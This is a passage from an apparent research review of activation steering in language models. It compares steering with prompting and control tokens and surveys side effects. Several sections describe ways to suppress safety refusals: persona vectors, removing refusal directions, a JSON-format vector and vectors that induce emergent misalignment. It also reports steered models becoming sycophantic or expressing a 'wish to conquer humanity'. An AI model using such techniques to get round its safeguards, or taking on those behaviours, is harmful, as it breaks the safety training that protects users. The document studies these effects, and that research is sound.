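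Moderate similarity between the directions is enough to explain these results. Suppose one category's direction is (1, 1, 0) and another's is (1, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is only 0.5, but adding either one to the model's activations changes the first coordinate by the same amount. If that coordinate determines whether the model refuses and the other two affect its wording, both directions will cause the same number of refusals, but in different styles.

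Joad and colleagues found evidence of such a structure with sparse autoencoders. A small set of features was active in refusals across all 11 categories, and a larger set in only one or a few. Removing a direction also gave different results from adding one. In Gemma, removing any single category's direction reversed at most 14% of refusals, while removing one built from all 11 categories reversed 81%. A direction from one category probably contains only part of what the categories share.

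### Recognising harm and refusing

Zhao and colleagues (2025) reported that models encode harmfulness separately from refusal. A model could therefore recognise that a request is harmful and still answer it, or refuse a request that it does not represent as harmful. Joad and colleagues cite Zhang and Sun (2026), who similarly separate detecting harm from refusing.

In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) also found a separation between harm and refusal directions in the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B. A harm direction measured at the end of the user's request clearly distinguished harmful from harmless requests, but its cosine similarity with the refusal direction measured later was only 0.16.

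The similarity between the harm and refusal directions depends heavily on where they are measured. Reblitz-Richardson found a similarity of 0.977 at the end of the request, but the directions were built from overlapping groups of prompts, so this figure is weak evidence about whether refusal depends on harm. Within the model's written reasoning, where the groups overlap less, the similarity was 0.49. A "refusal direction" taken from the prompt may therefore largely measure harm.

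If harm recognition is a separate cause, changing it should also change the model's judgements. When the models had to judge a request, adding the harm direction reversed 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's replies and 23% of Llama-3.1-8B's. The Llama result disappeared in a stricter test against random vectors of the same size, so the causal evidence in this experiment comes only from Qwen.

Reblitz-Richardson also asked how much of a model's broader moral knowledge affects its refusals. The main test used OLMo-3-7B and 42 pairs of matched requests that called for opposite moral judgements. For each pair, the experiment copied activation differences from one request into the other just before the response, and measured the movement along a refusal direction and along a moral-judgement direction. It then copied only the part of the difference that lay within a set of moral directions, and gradually enlarged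 the set:

transfer = (effect of copying only the part within the set) / (effect of copying everything)

| Moral directions in the set | Transfer for moral judgement | Transfer for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

Adding moral directions beyond the third further improved moral judgement but not refusal. Copying a single harm direction gave 33% for refusal, about as much as any set of moral directions. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo depends on a narrow signal of harm and makes little use of the model's wider moral knowledge.

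The first part of that conclusion is too strong. If the harm direction accounts for a third of the effect, some other signal must account for most of the rest. The comparison with moral judgement is also uncertain, because a confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero. The experiment measured movement along a refusal direction, not actual refusals. Refusals would have been hard to count, because OLMo refused only about 17% of even the most severe requests in a separate test.

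Other models gave different results. In Llama-3.1-8B, the moral directions transferred 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement, so its refusals seem to depend broadly on moral content. The result for Qwen2.5-7B fell in between. A developer who wants to control refusal by changing how a model represents harm can't assume that the same change will work across model families.

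Adding text to a model's reasoning can also change whether it refuses, without a steering vector. Reblitz-Richardson started GPT-OSS's reasoning with text that described a harmless request as suspicious, and the model refused in all seven cases. Text arguing the other way sometimes led it to answer harmful requests.

### A compliant persona

A persona can suppress refusal even though its direction differs from the refusal direction. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) studied a "compliant" persona in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They built the persona vector from activations at the end of the prompt, under system prompts that encouraged or discouraged compliance. Their refusal direction was the difference in mean activations between 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts.

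They then gave the models 313 harmful requests and added the persona vector at layer 20. To see where the vector interfered with refusal, they also added the refusal direction before or after layer 20, or removed the activations' component along the persona direction at different layers.

| Condition | Refusals in Llama | Refusals in Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona vector at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
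| Persona, with refusal direction added at an earlier layer | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Persona, with refusal direction added at layer 22 | 42.8% | 69.6% |
| Persona, with refusal direction added at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5% | 70.0% |
| Persona, then persona component removed at layer 18 | 1.9% | 28.1% |
| Persona, then persona component removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Persona, then persona component removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
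| Persona, then persona component removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Persona, then a random component removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

Models that rarely refused did not always comply competently. With the persona vector alone, 56.2% of Llama's responses were incoherent or otherwise degenerate, and 42.2% complied.

Zhong and Li infer that the model still computes a refusal signal, but that the persona blocks its expression in the late layers. Adding the refusal direction in early layers does not bring refusals back, while adding it in late layers partly does. Removing the persona component at layer 20 or 22 restores refusal almost completely.

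The removal results are weaker evidence for a natural "gate" at those layers than they appear. The persona vector is added at layer 20, so removing its component there deletes it immediately. Removing the component at layer 18 doesn't affect the vector because it hasn't been added yet, and by layer 24 the vector has already influenced several layers. Almost any harmful vector added at layer 20 would produce this pattern, regardless of where an ordinary persona prompt has its effect. The experiment shows that the added vector acts mostly in the few layers after it enters, and the random-direction control shows that deleting an unrelated component does not help.

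The early addition is also hard to interpret. When both vectors were applied to Llama, Zhong and Li classified 95.8% of its responses as compliant. One automated judge marked 98.1% as unsafe, but another counted only 0.8% as successful harmful answers, and the score for leaked harmful information fell from 0.61 to 0.01. The refusal direction may therefore have greatly changed the content of the responses without producing the usual refusal phrases.

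Zhong and Li reject simple cancellation as an explanation because the persona and refusal directions are far from opposite, with a cosine similarity of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. But a large persona vector can still move an activation backwards along the refusal direction. At a cosine similarity of −0.18, a vector of length 10 moves it by −1.8. Whether that is enough to cancel refusal depends on how far harmful requests normally move the activation along that direction. None of the conditions added a random vector of the same size, so general disruption could also explain some of the lost refusals.

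Zhong and Li's finding may also apply when a developer combines a persona prompt with a refusal vector. Karny and colleagues found that prompts for a trait often move activations along that trait's persona vector. If a prompt for a compliant persona does the same, a refusal vector added at a middle layer may not make the model refuse, and adding it at a later layer may work better. However, Zhong and Li tested an added persona vector, not a persona prompt. A prompt acts at every layer and may shift activations less, so the developer would have to test the combination.

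### Refusing on instruction

If every refusal depends on the safety direction, refusals caused by an instruction should too. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. They compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals under a system prompt that told the model to refuse everything, including a harmless question about nuclear fission and fusion.

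Adding a single direction derived from harmful and harmless requests made the models refuse harmless questions. Removing it suppressed most refusals of harmful requests, even when the prompt also told the model to refuse anything harmful. But removing it had little effect when the prompt told the model to refuse everything. An instruction can therefore produce refusal without the direction that safety training uses.

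Wang and colleagues also looked for directions specific to instructed refusal. They had a model write refusals and helpful answers to the same harmless questions, and extracted up to five directions from the differences. Removing all five did not reliably stop Llama from refusing when instructed to. Removing several directions in Qwen made its text incoherent.

The experiment does not rule out a shared route in the last layers, because the removals covered only the middle third of each model and the instruction could have pushed the model towards refusal after that point. The instruction also included the sentence "State clearly that you cannot assist with the request." A model could follow that sentence as it would any instruction about wording, without first making a general decision to refuse. A prompt that ordered refusal without suggesting what to write would be a better test.

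Safety prompts may work differently from orders to refuse everything. Wollschläger and colleagues cite Zheng and colleagues (2024), who found that explicit safety prompts shifted activations along what they describe as a harmfulness direction. This is compatible with the small effect of safety prompts that Usama and Chang measured, since their similarity score ignores a shift common to all tokens. A safety prompt could make the model treat a request as more harmful, so that its usual safety mechanism produces the refusal. That would also explain why Wang and colleagues could suppress refusals under a safety instruction but not under a general one.

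The evidence for a common final route is strongest for steering. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering*, found that refusal vectors made by different methods use functionally interchangeable circuits when added at the same layer. Together with the features that Joad and colleagues found across refusal categories, this suggests that many steering vectors, and many refusals from safety training, converge on the same later computation. The earlier steps vary more. Harm recognition, missing information and a persona can each change whether or how the model refuses, through directions that only partly overlap.

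A model instructed to refuse may use only the later part of that route, or none of it. How refusal tokens relate to the route is even less certain. The token's probability depends on the activation at the last position before the response. Prompts and steering can both change that activation, but this does not show that the three methods cause refusal in the same way. A forced token may not act through the refusal direction either, since the model could have learned during fine-tuning to follow the token with refusal text regardless of the activation along that direction.

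## How reliably each method produces the requested behaviour

The largest tests of reliability compare prompts with steering and leave out control tokens. The best evidence on tokens is still the experiment by Radevski and colleagues, who found that trained tokens met combined format constraints somewhat more often than written instructions did in Qwen models.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers to unrelated requests. The researchers used 500 concepts for each of four combinations of model and layer. For prompting, another language model wrote a prompt for each concept, and the researchers placed it before the request. Most steering methods used 144 example responses per concept, half of which contained the concept. The researchers steered the model at 14 strengths on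 ten requests, chose the strength that scored best on five of them, and reported its score on the other five.

The score is the harmonic mean of the judge's ratings of 0, 1 or 2 for the concept (C), fluency (F) and relevance to the request (R):

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/F + 1/R)

Suppose a user asks how to sort a list, and the model replies with a fluent paragraph about the bridge that never mentions sorting. The reply gets 2 for the concept, 2 for fluency and 0 for relevance. The ordinary average of these ratings is 1.33, but the harmonic mean is 0, because it shrinks to 0 as the relevance rating does. A relevance of 0.01, for example, would give 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 100), or about 0.03.

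On Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, prompting scored an average of 1.075, a trained vector called ReFT-r1 scored 0.630, and difference in means scored 0.322. A single response can score only 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2, so difference in means must have scored zero on at least 68% of responses, even at the chosen strength. ReFT-r1 scored zero on at least 37% of responses, and prompting on at most 46%.

A direction can identify a concept well and still be poor at producing it. Difference in means did poorly at steering, but in a separate detection test its direction ranked a passage with the concept above one without it about 94% of the time, averaged over the four settings. A prompted language model did slightly worse on that test.

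### Later methods

Some of the gap came from how researchers trained the vectors. In AxBench, a plain vector trained by gradient descent at a fixed strength scored 0.024. Wu, Yu and colleagues (*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, 2025) kept the same kind of vector and objective but varied the strength at random during training and searched for good settings. This raised the score to 0.788, and training on preferences between responses raised it to 0.892. On one of the two Gemma-2-2B sets, the preference-trained vector beat prompting by 0.756 to 0.698, but on the newer and larger Gemma-3-27B, prompting led by 1.547 to 1.269.

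In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a steering vector's strength together with its direction. In their largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, they added the vector only at the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. It scored 1.102 on 100 concepts, compared with 1.060 for prompting. A similar vector on Gemma-2-9B scored only 0.905.

Other methods replace the fixed vector with a trained network. *HyperSteer* (2025) describes a network that produces a vector for each combination of request and description of the wanted behaviour. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes FLAS, a network that moves each activation in three steps and can change direction at each step. On the larger Gemma model, FLAS scored 1.185 on concepts from its training set. On new concepts it scored 1.113, against 1.091 for prompting and 0.934 for HyperSteer.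 Its lead of 0.022 over prompting is small, since the 95% confidence interval for FLAS on the smaller Gemma model extended about 0.05 either side of its score. On that smaller model, FLAS had a much larger lead over prompting on new concepts, scoring 1.015 against 0.762.

These are the scores on Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, for concepts that the trained methods had seen:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.322 |
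| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 |
| Vector trained at varying strengths | 0.788 |
| Vector trained on preferences | 0.892 |
| Vector added only to prompt tokens | 0.905 |
| Prompting | 1.075 |
| HyperSteer | 1.091 |
| Imitation of prompts at every layer | 1.120 |
| FLAS | 1.185 |

All the methods that outperform prompting adapt their intervention to the current input. FLAS also has 255 million trained parameters, far more than a steering vector, and was trained on about 16,000 concepts. In a test on the smaller model, it overtook prompting only once its training set reached a size somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 concepts. Learned interventions can therefore beat prompting on AxBench, but these results do not show that a simple steering vector is competitive with prompting.

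AxBench also found that sparse autoencoder features steered poorly, scoring 0.191. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut this in *Steering LLMs?*. When they used labelled examples to select and name the features, the features scored close to AxBench's result for LoRA, a common method that fine-tunes a small number of added weights. LoRA's score of 0.602 was itself well below the score for prompting.

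### Dispositions and knowledge

AxBench concepts are mostly topics and patterns in text. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours of five kinds. They steered Llama-3.1-8B with difference-in-means vectors at layer 15, and prompted the same model with "You are" followed by a description. GPT-4.1 scored each answer out of 100 for how strongly it showed the behaviour.

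| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Results for style, the fifth kind, were mixed. For example, steering could produce double spacing, but it was often worse than prompting at producing capital letters.

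Bas and Novak's explanation is that steering shifts dispositions the model already has but does not supply knowledge. On this view, a vector can make an answer more outgoing but can't add facts about Marie Curie's life.

The model had that knowledge, since it imitated public figures well when prompted, so the vector must fail to trigger recall. Some vectors can trigger it. Todd and colleagues' function vectors made models name a country's capital, although the question named the country. Imitating Curie requires recalling many facts that the question does not mention.

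Their own tests of steering strength do not fit the explanation well. At the best strengths, stock characters reached some of the highest scores, while personality traits peaked lower. The order in the table may therefore depend on which strengths it includes, although public figures did worst in both comparisons.

How the vectors were made could also explain part of the difference. Each vector came from five prompts for a behaviour and five for its opposite or a neutral alternative. "Extraverted" has a natural opposite, so subtracting one group from the other should leave mostly extraversion, whereas Marie Curie has none, so the subtraction may leave a mixture of physics, French, fame and much else. A better test would steer at several layers and score Curie's manner separately from the facts of her life. The explanation would be much stronger if her manner came through at every layer but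 the facts never did.

The near-tie on traits is also doubtful because steered answers were far less coherent than prompted ones, with average coherence scores of 49.3 and about 88 across all behaviours. When Heyman and Vandeputte compared the two methods at equal coherence in the same model, difference-in-means steering scored far below prompting on evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

### Steering and prompting in free-form text

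Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, moved to a more practical task, writing summaries. They steered 13 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, using difference-in-means vectors from 100 pairs of texts. Automatic measures scored the summaries for topical focus, sentiment, reading difficulty and toxicity. These are the averages for news summaries by the smallest Llama:

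| Property | Neutral prompt | Encouraging prompt | Steering, strength 1 | Steering, strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on the chosen topic | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Positive sentiment | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Reading difficulty (the aim was to lower it) | 6.00 | 5.00 | 4.94 | 5.40 |
| Toxicity | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

At strength 1, the steering vector and the prompt had similar effects. The vector controlled topic and sentiment better than the prompt only at strength 2, where it no longer simplified the text as well. Strong steering also made the summaries worse, while prompting barely affected their quality. In larger models, the two methods gave about equal control, because prompting improved more with model size.

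Combining a prompt with activation steering gave the strongest control. In Gemma 3 12B, a steering strength of 0.5 with a matching prompt shifted average sentiment to about 0.5, which took a strength of about 1.5 without the prompt. At moderate strengths, Llama 3B produced clearly toxic summaries only with both methods. A developer who wants a strong effect can therefore add a prompt and use a weaker vector, which risks less damage to the text.

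A vector that does almost nothing alone can still strengthen an instruction. In *Steer Like the LLM*, a constant vector trained for format instructions left Phi-3's success rate at about 12%, the same as with no control. Adding the vector to a prompt that contained the instruction raised the rate from 72.5% to 78.9%. The gain was larger in Mistral-7B, from 61.8% to 77.6%, but the vector also had a modest effect by itself in that model. Neither study tested whether a more emphatic prompt would have helped as much.

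### Variation across inputs and models

Averages can hide inputs on which steering does nothing or has the opposite effect, as Tan and colleagues found in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024). Bas and Novak recount that steering failed to produce many behaviours even when Tan and colleagues tried every layer and a range of strengths, and that some vectors reversed the intended behaviour. Spurious biases accounted for much of the effect on individual inputs. For example, if the answers that show a behaviour are more often labelled "A", a vector may partly steer the model towards choosing "A". *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds that vectors often generalise poorly when the prompt differs from those used to make them.

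A change of language is one such difference. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, present SteerScope, a suite that compares 23 methods under the same conditions. They trained each method as usual and then gave Gemma-2-2B requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. For each method they calculated how much of its benefit in English remained:

retention = (average gain in AxBench score in the four languages) / (gain in English)

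When requests were in other languages, prompting kept all of the gain it had in English, and the imitation of prompts at every layer kept 92%. Difference in means kept 46% because the text became less fluent and less relevant, although it added the concept about as often as in English. FLAS kept 43% because it added much less of the concept, with a gain of 0.47 on the 0–2 scale compared with 1.06 in English. Its strong AxBench score is therefore weak evidence of how well it works in other languages.

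Results also vary between models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Two of the methods were function vectors (Todd and colleagues) and task vectors (Hendel and colleagues). The third, DoLa, compares the next-word predictions of different layers and adds no vector. Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse. The original studies had used only a handful of models. Braun and colleagues could control sentiment and topic in all the model families they tried, so these failures don't extend to every kind of steering. But a developer can't assume that a vector method that works in one model will work in another.

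### Wording and length of prompts

The results of prompting also depend on the wording. In SteerScope, Yang and colleagues compared two ways of asking for a concept. One was a fixed sentence telling the model to include related content even if it made no sense, and the other was a prompt that DeepSeek-V3.2 had written for that concept. On Gemma-2-2B, the fixed sentence raised the concept rating by 0.765 and lowered relevance by 0.304, while the tailored prompt raised the concept rating by 0.957 and lowered relevance by 0.111.

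This difference changes the ranking. HyperSteer, the vector trained on preferences and the single-layer imitation of prompts raised the concept rating by 0.793, 0.919 and 0.784 respectively, more than the fixed sentence did but less than the tailored prompt did. Radevski and colleagues rearranged their instructions and found that the order also matters.

Long requests did not weaken prompting in tests by Bao and colleagues, who added concepts to answers to mathematics problems with prompts averaging about 1,000 tokens. Prompting scored 1.33 on Gemma-2-9B and 1.47 on Qwen2.5-32B, higher than on the short requests in AxBench, although the tasks differ. Their vectors for prompt tokens scored at most 0.58 and 1.08 on the same two models, respectively.

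The requested behaviour may be harder to maintain in a long answer. The very small Qwen model, for example, usually failed to stay in French throughout one. AxBench stops each response at 128 tokens, so it can't show whether a prompt or a vector loses its effect after that point.

### What can decide the winner

The choice of layer can matter as much as the choice of method. In AxBench, ReFT-r1 scored 0.630 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and 0.401 at layer 31. The two layers were tested on different lists of concepts, but prompting scored almost the same on both, so the lists were probably about equally hard. Using the same layer number in two models does not control for this, because the models can have different numbers of layers. SteerScope steers at layer 20 in both of its Gemma models, which is 77% of the way through the smaller one and 48% of the way through the larger.

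The position of the steered tokens also matters. When Bao and colleagues steered four tokens in Gemma-2-9B, their best score was 0.73 with all four at the start of the prompt, 0.77 with all four at the end, and 0.92 with two at each end.

The choice of steering strength can reverse which method does better. In Heyman and Vandeputte's tests on Qwen2.5-7B, difference in means beat the prompt only when they accepted less coherent text. Tuning the strength also gives steering an advantage that prompts seldom get. AxBench chose among 14 strengths for each concept but used only one prompt and scored one response per request. Prompting still beat the vectors in that study, and a search over wordings would probably have widened its lead.

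AxBench's judge, GPT-4o-mini, is another source of error. Five people each scored 30 steered responses to check it. Its ratings correlated with theirs at 0.58, and their ratings correlated with one another at 0.57. The judge was thus about as good as another person, but people agreed only moderately. Averaging over thousands of responses evens out random disagreement but not a consistent preference for one style.

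GPT-4o-mini both wrote AxBench's training responses and judged the outputs, so trained methods could have gained by learning a style it rates highly. Yang and colleagues had DeepSeek write the responses and kept GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The method that imitates prompts at every layer still scored higher than prompting for including the concept (1.31 compared with 0.96), so using the same model as writer and judge does not explain that result. A more basic weakness is that the judge rates relevance by topic alone, so a reply to someone asking how to sort a list can get full marks for relevance if it mentions sorting but gives no method.

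To compare the methods fairly, researchers would give each one the same examples and the same number of tuning attempts, counting each prompt wording as an attempt. Wu and colleagues did part of this by allowing 72 trial runs for each combination of steering method and training objective on the Gemma-2 models, but did not tune the prompts in the same way. A fair test would also require researchers to choose all settings on requests kept separate from the test requests, compare the methods at equal coherence and relevance, and report how many individual requests failed. They could also train a control token on the same examples; neither AxBench nor SteerScope includes one.

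## Side effects on ability, coherence and other behaviours

Steering a model to be more polite may also make its text less coherent, cause more arithmetic mistakes, or lead it to agree with users who are wrong. A test for one of these side effects can miss the others. A fluent answer may still contain a wrong sum, and an arithmetic test won't show whether the model has started agreeing with users' mistakes.

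### Why a vector changes more than its target

One cause is overlap between directions. Suppose politeness lies along u = (1, 0) and agreement with the user lies along w = (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1. Adding z = (5, 0) makes the model more polite, but it also moves the activation along w by

z·w = 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3

A developer can remove the overlap by subtracting the vector's projection onto w:

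z − (z·w)w = (5, 0) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, −2.4)

The new vector does not move the activation along w, but the correction also reduces the intended movement along u by 36%, to 3.2.

The other cause of side effects is steering strong enough to move activations outside the range the later layers were trained on. The resulting errors can affect grammar, arithmetic or anything else, whatever behaviour the vector was meant to change.

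Reversing the vector helps to distinguish side effects caused by overlap from those caused by distance. If overlap makes a model agree more, the opposite vector should make it agree less, whereas damage from distance should appear with either sign. Both patterns occur. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes improved scores on unrelated tests, and that reversing the vector removed or reversed the improvement. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models both towards and away from hallucination. A judge found slightly more hallucination in both directions, about 2.08 on a scale of 0 to 4 compared with 1.86 without steering, which looks more like general damage than control.

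### Steering within an ability budget

Raj's main experiment measured how strongly one can steer a model before its ability falls by more than a set limit. It covered seven behaviours, each in both directions, in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, for a total of 56 cases. For each case, Raj chose the steering strength that changed behaviour most while keeping accuracy losses on three tests of knowledge and common sense within that limit. The 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy had to exclude losses larger than the limit. Raj then tried the chosen settings on new questions.

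With a budget of one percentage point, no steering was possible in 32 of the 56 cases, and only 9 of the other 24 kept both the behaviour and the ability on new questions. With a budget of three points, 40 of 55 cases kept both, and with five points, 43 of 56 did.

Raj acknowledges that the one-point result partly reflects the size of the tests. Suppose steering changes whether the model is right on 4% of 1,500 questions, half for the better and half for the worse. The true loss is zero, but the standard error is √(0.04/1500), or about half a point, so the interval reaches a full point below zero and the setting is close to failing.

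The budget also protected only the abilities that Raj included in it. At the three-point settings, accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell by 10.2 points on average, although with 64 questions per case, only 14 of the 56 drops were individually clear. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts ordinary text less well, rose by 6.6%. This rise correlated closely with the size of the push (rank correlation 0.82), as expected if distance from the usual range were the cause. Llama 3.1 sometimes failed to finish an answer within 4,096 tokens. Steering only the first few tokens, as Zhu and Zhu did, can preserve more ability.

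### Costs at similar control strength

Yang and colleagues' results for Gemma-2-2B make it possible to compare the side effects of several methods that produce similar amounts of the target behaviour. These are changes from the uncontrolled model on scales of 0 to 2, at the strength that gave each method its best overall score:

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
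| Fixed prompt | 0.765 | 0.304 | 0.019 |
| Imitation of prompts, one layer | 0.784 | 0.592 | 0.377 |
| HyperSteer | 0.793 | 0.343 | 0.156 |
| Vector trained on preferences | 0.919 | 0.479 | 0.169 |
| Tailored prompt | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.014 |
| FLAS | 1.061 | 0.671 | 0.146 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 1.078 | 0.304 | 0.028 |

At similar gains, steering reduced fluency roughly 8 to 20 times as much as a prompt did. But HyperSteer reduced relevance only slightly more than the fixed prompt did.

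Yang and colleagues also averaged eleven measures of side effects, including knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and refusals. On both Gemma models, any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than the tailored prompt also had a worse average. For example, the all-layer imitation of prompts raised the concept rating by 1.30 on Gemma-2-9B but worsened the eleven measures by an average of 12% of their range. An average like this can hide a serious problem. If a method made the model answer an additional 40% of the harmful requests and changed nothing else, the average would worsen by only about 4% (0.4/11).

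### Changes in behaviours nobody targeted

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured these changes in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They steered three models towards about 50 behaviours each and had a judge rate the answers for 67 behaviours on a scale of 1 to 4. They used only steering strengths that left the text intact, so broken text does not explain the results. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of steered and rated behaviours showed a side effect, typically of 0.20 to 0.25 points, while steering in random directions changed the ratings by about 0.007 points.

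One pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in the side effects. Vectors tended to make answers either more elaborate, with more initiative and deeper explanations, or terser, with less initiative and shallower explanations.

Cosine similarity between the original directions predicted side effects poorly, explaining at most 19% of the variation for behaviours held out of the fit. The best of several variants explained 23%. A vector with low similarity to the refusal direction could still affect refusals. Cosine similarity predicts poorly partly because it is symmetric, while side effects often are not. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of the pairs where both were significant.

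Later layers can produce this asymmetry. Suppose the thoroughness vector is (1, 0), the uncertainty vector is (0, 1), and the later layers multiply any change by a matrix with rows (1, −0.5) and (0.5, 1). The thoroughness vector becomes (1, 0.5), which raises disclosure of uncertainty. The uncertainty vector becomes (−0.5, 1), which lowers thoroughness. The two vectors are at right angles where they are added, so checking for overlap there would not reveal either side effect.

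Ong and colleagues therefore used only unsteered text to estimate how a change at one layer affects a later one. They applied this estimate to a new vector and read the result with linear probes. The method correctly predicted whether a behaviour would rise or fall in 68% to 78% of the cases it flagged as major side effects.

### Benchmarks of safety effects

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, concentrated on safety. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to stop refusing, to hallucinate less or to show less bias, and then tested them on 18 datasets. Their measure of unintended change is

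entanglement = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

Squaring the differences keeps gains and losses from cancelling. If one score rises by 10 points and another falls by 10, the entanglement is 10 points rather than 0.

Reasoning changed little, with an average entanglement below 2 points. Social behaviours such as sycophancy, and judgements on moral and political questions, changed most. Vectors against hallucination shifted political answers to the left in Gemma and to the right in Llama, so a result in one model is a poor guide to another. Rejecting vectors that greatly changed next-token probabilities on ordinary requests reduced entanglement. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled when the target was refusal or hallucination. The refusal experiments only tested vectors that remove refusals, so the results may not apply to vectors that add them.

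A steering vector built for a purpose unrelated to safety can still make a model less safe. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) built a vector from instructions to answer in JSON, a structured data format. In three models, it raised the share of valid JSON from 61–69% to 69–81%, but on average the models also complied with more harmful requests. The researchers attribute this to the first few tokens, where the vector shifts the model towards a structured opening and away from the start of a refusal. A written request for JSON might have the same effect, since having to start with a bracket rules out opening with a refusal such as "Sorry".

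### Behavioural couplings

Two behaviours can also become linked when a model is trained on text that describes them together. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) created such links on purpose by training Qwen3.5-9B on 1,000 documents about a fictional character with two unrelated traits, mixed with ordinary web text. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. The trained model showed almost none of either trait by itself.

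They then made a steering vector for one trait and measured the other trait. To test whether overlap caused the result, they subtracted the projection onto the second trait's direction, as in the politeness example, and steered again. They also tried system prompts that asked for the first trait without mentioning anything related to the second.

| Trait requested | Trait measured | Steering | Steering without the overlap | System prompt |
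|---|---|---|---|---|
| Love of owls | Love of acacia trees | up to 60% | up to 70% | 56% |
| Interest in quantum mechanics | Wish to conquer humanity | up to 90% | up to 80% | 47% |
| Rubber-duck style | Discouraging friendships | up to 70% | up to 60% | 45% |

Neither the vectors nor the prompts brought out the second trait in models that had not read the documents. The steering figures are the highest found across many layers and strengths, and all are multiples of ten, which suggests ten answers per setting. The small differences between the two steering columns therefore mean little, but the side effect clearly remained after the overlap was removed. Removing the overlap deleted only one estimated direction at one layer, so the vector could still have brought out the second trait along another direction or through later layers.

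Developers can't avoid an unwanted coupling between behaviours by switching from steering vectors to prompts, because both can trigger it. Hahm and colleagues did not test whether vectors and prompts trigger it through the same internal state.

### Emergent misalignment from steering

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) later tested whether a steering vector can have the same effect.

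They fine-tuned a copy of each model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, ran the original and the copy on the same programming requests, and averaged the difference in activations. They then added three times this average to the original model at two to four neighbouring layers, while it read a request and began to answer. The tests were two sets of harmful requests, mostly unrelated to code. An answer counted only if judges found it both harmful and coherent. These are the rates on the first set, which has 313 requests:

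| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.4% |

On the second set, the steered models gave harmful answers to between 15% and 62% of requests. As a control, Cao and colleagues built a vector for Qwen3.5-27B in the same way from secure code. It produced no harmful answers on either set, and nearly all the answers were coherent. The content of the training data therefore seems to matter. But they did not rescale the two vectors to the same length, so the secure-code vector may have changed the model's activations less. A random vector of matching length would be another useful control, because Korznikov and colleagues found that even random vectors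 can weaken refusals.

The comparison with fine-tuning is also at unequal strength, since the vector was three times the average change that fine-tuning had made. Strength had a large effect in a separate test on Qwen3.5-27B at other layers, where the harmful rate was 0.3% at a strength of 1, 37.4% at 2.5 and 0% at 5. Only 4 of the model's 313 answers at a strength of 5 were coherent, so the 0% rate does not mean the model had become safe again.

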